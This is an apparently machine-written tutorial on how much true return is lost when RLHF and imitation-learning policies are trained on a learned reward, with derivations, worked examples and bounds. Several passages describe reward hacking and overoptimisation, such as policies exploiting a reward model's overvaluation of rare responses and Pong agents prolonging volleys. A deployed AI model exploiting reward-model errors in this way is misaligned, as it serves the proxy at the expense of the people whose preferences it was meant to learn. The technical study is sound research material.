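# The Imitation Gap: How Much True Return Is Lost by Training a Policy on a Learned Reward

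## Learning a reward from human feedback and training a policy on it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more reward over time. It suits tasks whose reward can be written as a formula, such as the score in a video game. Many tasks that people care about have no such formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A simple function of the robot's sensor readings would capture the intended result only roughly, and training on it will often produce behaviour that earns a high reward without satisfying the owner.

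A common way around this is to learn the reward from people. People give feedback on behaviour, developers use it to fit a model that predicts how good any behaviour is, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a system to score highly on that model. For chatbots, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The *true reward*, R, scores behaviour as the people giving feedback want it scored, and nobody can write it down. The *learned reward*, R̂ (read "R-hat"), also called the reward model, is the estimate of R fitted to the feedback. Training uses R̂, but people want a high R. The resulting shortfall in true reward, compared with the best possible system, is usually called *regret* or the suboptimality gap. The term *imitation gap* comes from imitation learning, where the shortfall is measured against the expert whom the system copies. Here it covers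 both comparisons, with the best possible system as the standard unless the text names another.

### The two stages

In the first stage, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer on average. The reward model, a neural network, learned from these answers to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour. In the second stage, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation, to maximise the learned reward. The stages overlapped because the contractors kept comparing new clips of the policy's latest behaviour. With 700 comparisons per task, the policies on eight simulated robotics tasks came close to the performance of policies trained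 on the tasks' real reward functions. The method also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the procedure to text. They started from the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2 and had labellers pick the best of four continuations of a passage. After 5,000 such choices about style, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

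Comparisons are only one kind of feedback. A person can also demonstrate the task. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe two stages for this case: inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward function under which the expert's behaviour scores higher than all other behaviour, and ordinary reinforcement learning then extracts a policy from it. A person can also watch a robot work and take over when it goes wrong. *RLIF* (2023) uses the expert's decision to intervene as the reward signal. *UniIntervene++* (2026) summarises the method as giving a negative reward at the onset of an intervention, which leaves almost no separate reward-learning stage. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses an even sparser signal, an emergency stop that an expert triggers when something bad happens. These kinds of feedback can also be combined. *Reward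 learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) infers a single reward function from both demonstrations and comparisons.

### States, actions and expected return

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state s, and the policy π chooses action a with probability π(a|s). A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on s and a. The initial state is drawn from a starting distribution, and a reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Some formulations leave out the discount and stop the episode after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

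The *expected return* of a policy is the total reward that it collects on average:

J_R(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The subscript on J identifies the reward used to compute a policy's return, so J_R(π) is the return of π under the true reward and J_R̂(π) is its return under the learned reward.

A second way of writing the return turns out to be more useful for studying errors in the reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define the *occupancy measure* of a policy as the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state:

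η_π(s, a) = Σₜ γ^t · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a, when π acts)

At step t, the average reward is the probability of each state-action pair times the reward of that pair, summed over all pairs. Discount this by γ^t, add up the steps, and collect the terms that belong to the same pair. The result is

J_R(π) = Σ η_π(s, a) · R(s, a), with the sum over all pairs (s, a).

For example, in a task with one state, two actions and γ = 0.9, the discount weights add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy that takes the first action 70% of the time has an occupancy of 7 for the first action and 3 for the second. If the first action earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing, the return is 7.

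In this formula, η describes what a policy does and R describes how it is valued, so replacing R with R̂ leaves η unchanged. Representing a policy by its occupancy measure also loses nothing important. Ho and Ermon cite an earlier theorem that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, except for the policy's choices in states it never reaches, which don't affect the return.

Most work on language models uses a simpler version in which the episode ends after one step. The state is a prompt x, the action is an entire response y, and there are no transitions or discounting. Expected return is the average of R(x, y) over prompts from a fixed distribution and responses from π(y|x), and the occupancy of a prompt-response pair is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given that prompt. A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece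 of a word) at a time, but the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. Treating the response as one action therefore gives the same return, as long as the reward depends only on the finished response.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A comparison is not a number, so stage one needs an assumption about how rewards give rise to choices. Nearly everyone uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the prompt x it reads

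P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Here σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 in reward gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points likewise predicts who wins. In their setting, the reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards at each moment in it.

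Fitting then proceeds by maximum likelihood, which means picking the R̂ that makes the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Write y⁺ for the response that the labeller preferred and y⁻ for the other one. With N comparisons, the loss to minimise is

L(R̂) = −(1/N) Σ log σ( R̂(x, y⁺) − R̂(x, y⁻) ).

The loss on a comparison is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. When the feedback consists of comparisons, stage one is just gradient descent on this loss.

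The loss depends only on differences in reward, so the data cannot determine the level of R̂. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any function of the prompt alone to a reward leaves every preference probability unchanged. Developers set the level by convention. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's output.

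*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the same idea to other kinds of feedback. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward. In a comparison, the options are the two items being compared. In a demonstration, they are all the behaviours the person could have shown. A person who switches a robot off has chosen to stop it rather than let it carry on as planned. The formula multiplies the reward by a coefficient for how rational the person is. When the coefficient is zero, the choices are random, and as it grows, they approach perfect consistency.

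People may not fit such a formula well. Christiano and colleagues found it helpful to assume that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better, and the plain Bradley–Terry model makes such mistakes extremely rare. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four samples in two of their tasks, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. Theoretical work still uses the model. Both *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) start from a hidden true reward that produces the labels through it.

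### From the reward model to a policy

Stage two could simply maximise J_R̂(π). For language models, developers usually hold the policy back with a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy* π_ref, the model as it was before reward training:

maximise over π: E[ R̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over prompts and over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π_ref would rarely give. A larger weight β penalises departures from π_ref more heavily. Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, two qualities that the labellers' instructions did not cover.

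This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation in Rafailov and colleagues is short. Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is the average over π of R̂(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(R̂(y)/β) ] ).

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and let π̂ be the expression divided by Z. The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π̂) − log Z. The choice of π has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore π̂ itself:

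π̂(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( R̂(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its learned reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose there are only two responses. π_ref gives the common one, with a learned reward of 0, 99% of the time and the rare one, with a learned reward of 1, 1% of the time. After training, the policy gives the rare response 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2, and 99.6% at β = 0.1.

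Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since it sums over every possible response. Developers therefore approach the optimum by reinforcement learning, for a long time mostly with proximal policy optimization. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model, where Z cancels, so they could train the policy directly on the comparisons. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), merges the two stages into one, but the trained policy still corresponds to some learned reward, and its true return is just as uncertain.

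### Why the training score is not enough

Progress in stage two is measured by J_R̂(π), which can rise without any rise in J_R(π), the return that the people who gave the feedback care about. In the example of the two responses above, suppose the rare response has a true reward of −1 but R̂ gives it 1, and both functions give the common response 0. Before training, the learned return is 0.01 and the true return is −0.01, so the reward model looks almost perfect on average. Training with β = 0.1 raises the learned return to 0.996 and lowers the true return to −0.996.

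The error was hard to notice beforehand because, when labellers judge pairs of responses from π_ref, only about two pairs in a hundred compare the rare response with the common one. After training, however, the policy gives the rare response almost every time. Ziegler and colleagues describe this as a large distributional shift between the text the reward model trains on and the text it later has to score. They addressed this by continuing to collect labels on the policy's current output. In one summarisation task, labellers preferred the policy trained that way 71% of the time over one whose reward model had used only the original model's output, but in the style tasks the extra labels made no real difference.

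Christiano and colleagues saw the same thing in Pong, where they could check the outcome against the real score. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to volleys that went on indefinitely. Further training on a flawed reward can even lower the true return while the learned return keeps rising, an effect known as overoptimisation. Measuring the loss therefore requires scoring the finished policy's behaviour with the true reward, however accurate the reward model is on the data that people labelled.

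## Definition of the gap and what it measures

On its own, the true return of a trained policy means little. A return of 0.8 is excellent if no policy can earn more than 0.81, and poor if another policy could earn 5. A measure of loss therefore needs a second policy to compare against, the *comparator*. In imitation learning the obvious choice is the expert who gave the demonstrations. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, write π_E for the expert's policy and define the imitation gap of a learner's policy π as

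J_R(π_E) − J_R(π)

They work with a fixed number of steps, no discounting, and rewards between −1 and 1. The learner sees what the expert does but never sees R, so it has to shrink a quantity that it cannot compute. Writing both returns in terms of occupancy measures explains why this is possible at all:

J_R(π_E) − J_R(π) = Σ [ η_E(s, a) − η_π(s, a) ] · R(s, a)

where η_E is the expert's occupancy measure. A learner that takes every action in every state as often as the expert does makes every bracket zero, and then the gap is zero whatever R happens to be. Swamy and colleagues build on this idea to bound the gap for learners that match the expert only approximately.

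When people give comparisons, there is often no expert. A labeller can judge which of two proofs is clearer without being able to write either. The natural replacement for π_E is the optimal policy π*, the one with the highest true return of all:

gap(π̂) = J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂), where J_R(π*) = max over π of J_R(π)

This gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no policy does better than π̂. The learned reward R̂ does not appear in the formula and affects the gap only through the policy it produces. The gap also depends on the random sample of feedback, because a different sample would have led to a different R̂ and π̂. Theorems about the gap therefore usually hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, for some small δ.

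The two definitions agree if the expert is optimal. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption and so describes the imitation gap as non-negative.

Other papers give the same quantities different names. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "performance gap" for the loss relative to the expert under an unknown test reward. *RLIF* uses "suboptimality gap" for the loss relative to the optimal policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) uses "sub-optimality" for the same loss, but its "performance gap" is the difference between a policy trained by RLHF and one trained by DPO. "Regret" can mean the loss of one finished policy or, as in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), the losses of successive policies added up over many rounds of learning.

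The term "imitation gap" remains common in imitation learning, including in work that also learns a reward. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses it for the true return that policies trained on a sequence of learned rewards lose relative to the expert. The term does not seem to have spread to work on preference data, although the formula does not depend on the kind of feedback. For games with very large populations, Ramponi and colleagues and *Mean Field Correlated Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) use related gaps that measure how much one player could gain by deviating while everyone else keeps to the learned policy.

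### A different problem with the same name

Some researchers use "imitation gap" for a problem that arises when an expert has information that the agent imitating it lacks. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, illustrate it with a set of doors. In the version with four doors, the first opens only with a fixed code, which an agent has to find by trial and error, and the reward behind it is 1. The other three need no code. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, hides a reward of 2, and the other two hide −2 each. The expert knows which door hides the 2 and opens it. An agent without that knowledge sees the expert open the second, third and fourth doors equally often, so it learns to choose among them at random and earns −2/3 on average. It would have done better to learn the code and collect 1 every time.

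Weihs and colleagues define the imitation gap as the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's. They prove that a student who imitates perfectly learns an average of the teacher's policy over all the situations that look the same to the student. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) also uses the name for a mismatch in what the expert and the learner can observe. In one of its examples, gold worth 10 lies behind one door and a tiger worth −100 behind the other, and listening at the doors costs 1. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. An imitator doesn't listen either, and with little discounting it earns about −45, while an agent that listens first earns about 9.

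Hidden information is one possible cause of a gap in return. In the doors example, the expert earns 2 and the imitator earns −2/3, so the gap in the sense of Swamy and colleagues is 2⅔. Any policy that lacks the expert's knowledge would lose at least 1 of this. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) connects the two meanings by defining the gap as the difference in return and studying experts who see variables that the learner does not. Below, "imitation gap" always means a difference in true return.

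### Three learned rewards for three responses

A small example shows that the gap is only weakly related to the usual measures of a reward model's quality. Suppose one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. In the feedback data, A makes up 50% of responses, B 49% and C 1%. The best policy always gives A, so J_R(π*) = 1.

The table compares three learned rewards. For each, it gives the average absolute difference from the true reward on the data, and the share of pairs of different responses drawn from the data that the learned reward ranks correctly. The last two columns show the response picked by a policy that maximises the learned reward, and the resulting gap.

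| Learned reward of A, B, C | Average error | Pairs ranked correctly | Policy picks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 1.5 | 0.065 | 96% | C | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 0 | 0.149 | 4% | B | 0.2 |
| 15, 13, 5 | 13.0 | 100% | A | 0 |

The learned reward with the smallest average error leads to the largest gap possible in this task. It scores well because it ranks A above B, and about 96% of the pairs compare A with B. But it badly overrates C, which rarely appears in the data, and one such mistake is enough to mislead a policy that maximises the reward. The second learned reward ranks B above A and therefore fails on nearly every pair, but the policy loses little return because B is almost as good as A. The third, 10R + 5, gives values far from the true ones but ranks the responses correctly.

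*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that developers judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons it was not trained on, its calibration and downstream behaviour, and not treat its raw score as an absolute utility. The third row supports the warning about raw scores. The first two rows suggest that accuracy is also a weak guide, at least when the data is as lopsided as it is here. Similarly, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily yield stronger language models.

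### The choice of comparator

Suppose the expert in this example always gives B. A policy that has learned to give A then has a gap of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 relative to the expert. Relative to the optimal policy, its gap is zero. The two gaps always differ by the expert's own shortfall:

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) = [ J_R(π*) − J_R(π_E) ] + [ J_R(π_E) − J_R(π̂) ]

A policy that matches a mediocre expert has closed the gap to that expert but may still be far from optimal.

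Negative gaps also occur in practice. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) trained reward models for video games on 12 demonstrations and pairwise labels of which was better. Policies trained on these rewards outperformed the demonstrator. This is possible because rankings add information that the demonstrations alone lack. For example, if the better demonstrations get further along a road, the fitted reward may increase with distance, and a policy can then drive further than any demonstrator did. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes an earlier method, T-REX, as able to extrapolate beyond imperfect behaviour in this way. For such methods, the optimal policy is a more informative standard than the expert, which is too low.

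The optimal policy can also be too high a standard, because a neural network of limited size cannot represent every policy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that much of imitation learning theory nevertheless assumes that the learner could represent the expert's policy exactly. One response is to compare π̂ with the best policy in the learner's own class Π, as Shi and colleagues do when they define their "oracle value" as the maximum over Π.

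Comparing a policy with the best one in its class isolates the losses that better feedback or better training could remove, but it leaves out losses caused by the limits of the class itself. Suppose response A is worth 1 and response B is worth 0 on one prompt, and the values are reversed on a second, equally common prompt. A policy that reads the prompt can earn an average of 1. If the class contains only policies that ignore the prompt, the best of them earns 0.5. Its gap is zero within the class, but a user would notice the 0.5 it loses relative to the optimum.

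Researchers also choose weaker comparators so that they can prove useful guarantees. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* develops a weaker benchmark policy because methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons, cannot in general reach the optimal policy. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) defines the gap relative to any chosen policy π. Its guarantee is tighter for comparators that the feedback data covers well and that stay close to the reference policy. A tight guarantee relative to such a policy may not be very interesting, but a guarantee relative to the optimal policy may be too loose to use.

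A developer may also want to know whether training on the learned reward helped at all. The right comparator for this is the reference policy, and a positive gap then means that training made the model worse.

### Scales for the gap

The gap is measured in units of true reward, so doubling R doubles the gap. When labellers compare responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in true reward between two responses determines how often they prefer one to the other. If π* and π̂ each give a single response to a prompt and the gap is 1, labellers will prefer the response from π* 73% of the time. In other tasks the units are arbitrary, so gaps from two tasks are hard to compare.

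Lukas Fluri and colleagues, in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong that summarises a conference paper of theirs, therefore divide the gap by the range of returns that policies can attain. The result is the *normalised regret*:

Reg_R(π̂) = ( max J_R − J_R(π̂) ) / ( max J_R − min J_R )

Here the maximum and minimum are over all policies. Normalised regret is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for a worst possible one, and multiplying R by 10 does not change it. In the three-response example, the range is 1 − 0 = 1, so the gaps in the table are also the normalised regrets. If every policy earns the same return, the formula is undefined.

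The drawback is that the scale depends on the worst policy. Suppose the best policy earns 10, an ordinary one 0, and a disastrous one −990. The ordinary policy then has a normalised regret of only 0.01, although it earns none of the best policy's return. Language models could in principle produce extremely harmful text, so a normalised regret close to zero may hide differences that users care about.

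The gap can also be expressed as a ratio. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study *distortion*, the ratio of users' optimal average utility to their average utility under the RLHF policy. A ratio is meaningful only if the reward scale has a meaningful zero. If the optimal return is 1 and the policy's return is 0.8, the ratio is 1.25. Adding 9 to every reward lowers the ratio to 1.02 but leaves the difference at 0.2.

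### The gap with a KL penalty

Much of the theory of training language models counts the KL penalty as part of the objective. The penalised true return is

J_β(π) = J_R(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy that maximises J_β, written π*_β, has the same formula as the policy trained on R̂, with R in place of R̂ throughout, including in Z(x). The same derivation shows that, for any policy π,

J_β(π) = β · E[ log Z(x) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π*_β)

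The first term does not depend on π. For π = π*_β the second term vanishes, so J_β(π*_β) = β · E[ log Z(x) ]. Subtracting one equation from the other gives an exact identity, which *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) states as a lemma:

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*_β)

The loss in penalised return is thus β times the KL divergence between the trained policy and the ideal one. This divergence is an average over π's own responses, so the loss is large when π often gives responses that π*_β would almost never give. The identity also makes proofs easier by replacing rewards with probabilities. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* uses it to show that the gap behaves like a weighted square of the error in the policy's parameters, so halving the error cuts the gap to roughly a quarter.

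Suppose the reference policy gives the three responses A, B and C as often as they appear in the data, and β = 0.5. The ideal policy π*_β then gives A 60.3% of the time, B 39.6% and C 0.2%. The policy trained on the first learned reward, which ranks C highest, gives C only 3.6% of the time, and its penalised gap is 0.04. The penalised gap is 0.02 for the second learned reward and largest, at 0.21, for the third, 10R + 5.

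That is the reverse of what happened without a penalty. Multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, so the policy trained on 10R + 5 moves much further from the reference policy than it should and gives A 98% of the time. Its true return is nearly perfect, but the penalty for moving so far outweighs the improvement. The 5 has no effect, because any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels against Z(x). At β = 0.1, the first learned reward again produces a large gap. The policy gives C 86% of the time, and the penalised gap is 1.16, more than the largest possible gap without the penalty.

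*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* defines a third version. It keeps π*_β as the comparator but scores both policies without the penalty, on the grounds that in many practical settings this is the cost that people care about. Unlike the other two versions, this one can be negative, because π*_β does not maximise the unpenalised return. For the policy trained on 10R + 5 at β = 0.5, the three versions give very different answers:

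- relative to the optimal policy, without the penalty: 0.004
- relative to π*_β, without the penalty: −0.08
- relative to π*_β, with the penalty: 0.21

Whether the gap should include the penalty depends on the penalty's purpose. If the penalty is only a safeguard against errors in R̂, it should not count once training is over, since moving far from π_ref does no harm if the resulting policy is good. If it stands for something people want but the reward omits, such as coherent text, leaving it out would understate the loss. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends the penalised version to other measures of distance from the reference policy and calls the result the "value suboptimality gap". The meaning of a small reported gap therefore depends on whether the comparator is π* or π*_β.

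### Changes to the reward that leave the gap at zero

Without a penalty, many different learned rewards have the same optimal policies as the true reward, so training on any of them until the policy is optimal loses no true return. The third row of the table is an example.

If R̂ = cR for some positive number c, every policy's return under R̂ is c times its return under R, so the best policy remains the best. If c = 0, every policy is optimal under R̂, and the gap depends on which one the training algorithm produces.

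Adding a constant k to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best if every policy collects it equally often. In a task with a fixed horizon of T steps, each return rises by kT, and in a task that continues forever with discount factor γ, each return rises by k/(1 − γ). *RLIF* relies on this when it replaces a penalty for each intervention with a reward of 1 for each step without an intervention. In tasks that a policy can end early, however, a constant can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot receives −1 per step until it reaches a door, so the best policy is to get there quickly. If 2 is added to the reward at every step, the robot receives +1 for each step before it reaches the door, and the best policy is never to arrive. Similarly, a constant added to the reward for each token of text can favor longer or shorter responses, depending on its sign.

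*Potential-based shaping* is less obvious. Choose any bounded function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to the next state s′. Over a whole episode, the added terms are

[ γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) ] + γ[ γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ] + γ²[ γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) ] + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The policy does not choose that state, so every policy's average return shifts by the same amount. If the episode ends, Φ must be zero at the end for the other terms to cancel. In the robot example, Φ might be higher near the door. The robot then gets a bonus for walking towards the door, but it gains nothing by walking back and forth because it loses the bonus whenever it retreats.

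A change that preserves the order of the rewards is harmless when the episode has one step and the policy can choose any response, but it can change which plan is best when rewards add up over time. Suppose one plan earns 3 and then 0, and another earns 2 and then 2. The second is better, by 4 to 3. Squaring the rewards preserves their order, but the first plan then wins by 9 to 8. T-REX makes an order-preserving change when it passes its learned rewards through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes large values together, before training a policy on them. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* reports better performance for its own method without that step.

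A numerical comparison of R̂ and R can therefore be badly misleading unless it first removes the harmless differences. Some distances between reward functions are designed to remove them. With a KL penalty, there are fewer to remove because differences in scale are no longer harmless.

### What a single number leaves out

The gap is a difference between averages, so it doesn't distinguish a policy that always earns 0.9 from one that earns −99 in one case out of 1,000 and 1 in the rest. Both have an average return of 0.9, and if the best policy earns 1, both have a gap of 0.1. In theory, R already measures how bad a disaster is, and people who mind it more should assign it a reward lower than −99, but that is hard to capture with a function fitted to comparisons. The average also depends on the distribution of prompts. If dangerous requests make up one prompt in 10,000, a policy that handles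 all of them badly may still have a tiny gap.

Researchers can also look at bad outcomes separately. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) considers many reward functions that fit the preferences, computes a policy's return under each, and reports a 95% lower bound beside the mean. This bound addresses uncertainty about the reward rather than bad luck in a single episode. It failed to flag one policy that did nothing, which received a very high mean and lower bound despite scoring no points.

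The size of the gap also doesn't identify the cause of the loss. The reward model may be wrong, the policy class may be too small, or the training algorithm may not have found the best policy for R̂. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can cause this last problem. If it gives nearly equal rewards to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, training has almost no signal to follow, and the true reward rises extremely slowly. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* splits the gap into one part for the reward and one for the policy, which narrows down the cause.

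The most serious problem with the definition is that it assumes a true reward exists. If people disagree, it is unclear whose reward R should be. Suppose 70% of users value response X at 1 and response Y at 0, and the other 30% value X at 0 and Y at 4. If the standard is average utility, as in the work of Oko and colleagues, X is worth 0.7 and Y is worth 1.2. Suppose also that each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model and a developer pools all the answers. X wins 52% of the comparisons, so the learned reward ranks X first, and the trained policy has a gap of 0.5. If the standard is majority rule, the same policy is correct, because 70% of users prefer X. Collecting more comparisons would not settle which standard defines the true reward.

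## How errors in the learned reward become lost return

The gap is a difference between true returns, but training uses only the learned reward. A short calculation connects the two. Start from the definition:

gap(π̂) = J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂)

Subtract and add the best policy's learned return, J_R̂(π*):

gap(π̂) = J_R(π*) − J_R̂(π*) + J_R̂(π*) − J_R(π̂)

Then do the same with the trained policy's learned return, J_R̂(π̂), and group the terms in pairs:

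gap(π̂) = [ J_R(π*) − J_R̂(π*) ] + [ J_R̂(π*) − J_R̂(π̂) ] + [ J_R̂(π̂) − J_R(π̂) ]

The added terms cancel, so the equation holds for any learned reward and any trained policy. Its three brackets are:

- the *undervaluation of the best policy*, which is how much more π* earns under R than under R̂
- the *optimisation term*, which is how much better π* scores on the learned reward than the trained policy does
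- the *overvaluation of the trained policy*, which is how much more π̂ earns under R̂ than under R

Let the *optimisation error*, ε_opt, be the highest learned return that any policy can reach minus the learned return of π̂. The optimisation term is at most ε_opt, because the learned return of π* can't exceed that maximum. If training finds the best policy for R̂, ε_opt is zero and the optimisation term is zero or negative.

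The table applies the equation to the three learned rewards from the earlier example, where A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.

| Learned reward of A, B, C | Undervaluation of π* | Optimisation term | Overvaluation of π̂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 15, 13, 5 | −14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

In the first row, nearly all of the loss comes from overvaluing C. The two valuation errors add up to 1.6, and subtracting C's 0.6 lead over A under the learned reward leaves a loss of 1. In the last row, two very large errors cancel exactly.

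The split also holds when the return includes a KL penalty. The penalty depends on the policy, not the reward, so it drops out of both valuation errors and affects only the optimisation term.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) uses the same trick to separate different causes. It compares performance on the training data with expected performance, and obtains a concentration error, an optimisation error and a generalisation error.

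### A learned reward that is nearly right everywhere

Suppose R̂ differs from R by at most ε for every action in every state. For any policy π, the occupancy formula then gives

| J_R̂(π) − J_R(π) | = | Σ η_π(s, a) · [ R̂(s, a) − R(s, a) ] | ≤ ε · Σ η_π(s, a) = ε / (1 − γ)

The last step holds because the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). The inequality applies to π* and to π̂, so each valuation error is at most ε/(1 − γ), and

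gap(π̂) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ) + ε_opt

In the one-step case of a language model, this bound becomes 2ε + ε_opt. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* traces this kind of argument to the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002.

With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, but returns are also up to 100 times larger than single rewards. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the factor by multiplying every occupancy by 1 − γ. The occupancies then add up to 1, the return becomes an average reward per step, and the bound is 2ε again.

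The factor of 2 is necessary. If two responses have true rewards of 1 and 0.8, and the learned reward gives both 0.9, then ε is 0.1. A policy that always gives the worse response is optimal under R̂, but it loses 0.2 in true return, which is 2ε.

### Errors that cancel

The uniform bound can also be far larger than the true gap. If R̂ = R + 5 in a one-step task, then ε is 5 and the bound is 10, but a policy that maximises R̂ has no gap. The learned reward overvalues both policies by 5, so the two valuation errors, −5 and 5, cancel.

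To see this in general, write e(s, a) for the error R̂(s, a) − R(s, a). The two valuation errors together are

Σ [ η_π̂(s, a) − η_π*(s, a) ] · e(s, a)

Both occupancy measures have the same total, so a constant error contributes nothing. We can therefore subtract any constant from e before applying the bound. Subtracting the midpoint between the largest and smallest errors gives the tightest bound, replacing 2ε with the difference between those two errors. For the learned reward that overrates C, the errors range from −0.1 to 1.5, so the bound falls from 3 to 1.6.

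For language models, the constant can differ between prompts because both policies answer the same prompts. This matters because such a constant cannot be determined from comparisons. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data* that their bounds require only the differences in reward between responses to be accurate.

In longer tasks, potential-based shaping has the same effect as the constant, shifting every policy's return by the same amount. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining* uses this to show that a learner only has to approximate some shaped version of R. This weaker requirement is useful because even someone who knew the expert's policy and the whole environment could not, in general, recover R itself.

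### Accuracy on the data and the coverage coefficient

Nobody can check a reward model on every possible response. A more realistic assumption is that it is accurate on average over the feedback data. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the data in which action a appears in state s, and let ε_μ be the average absolute error:

ε_μ = Σ μ(s, a) · | R̂(s, a) − R(s, a) |

Let d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · η_π(s, a) be the visiting frequency of policy π. The *coverage coefficient* of π is the largest ratio between the two frequencies:

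C(π) = max over (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

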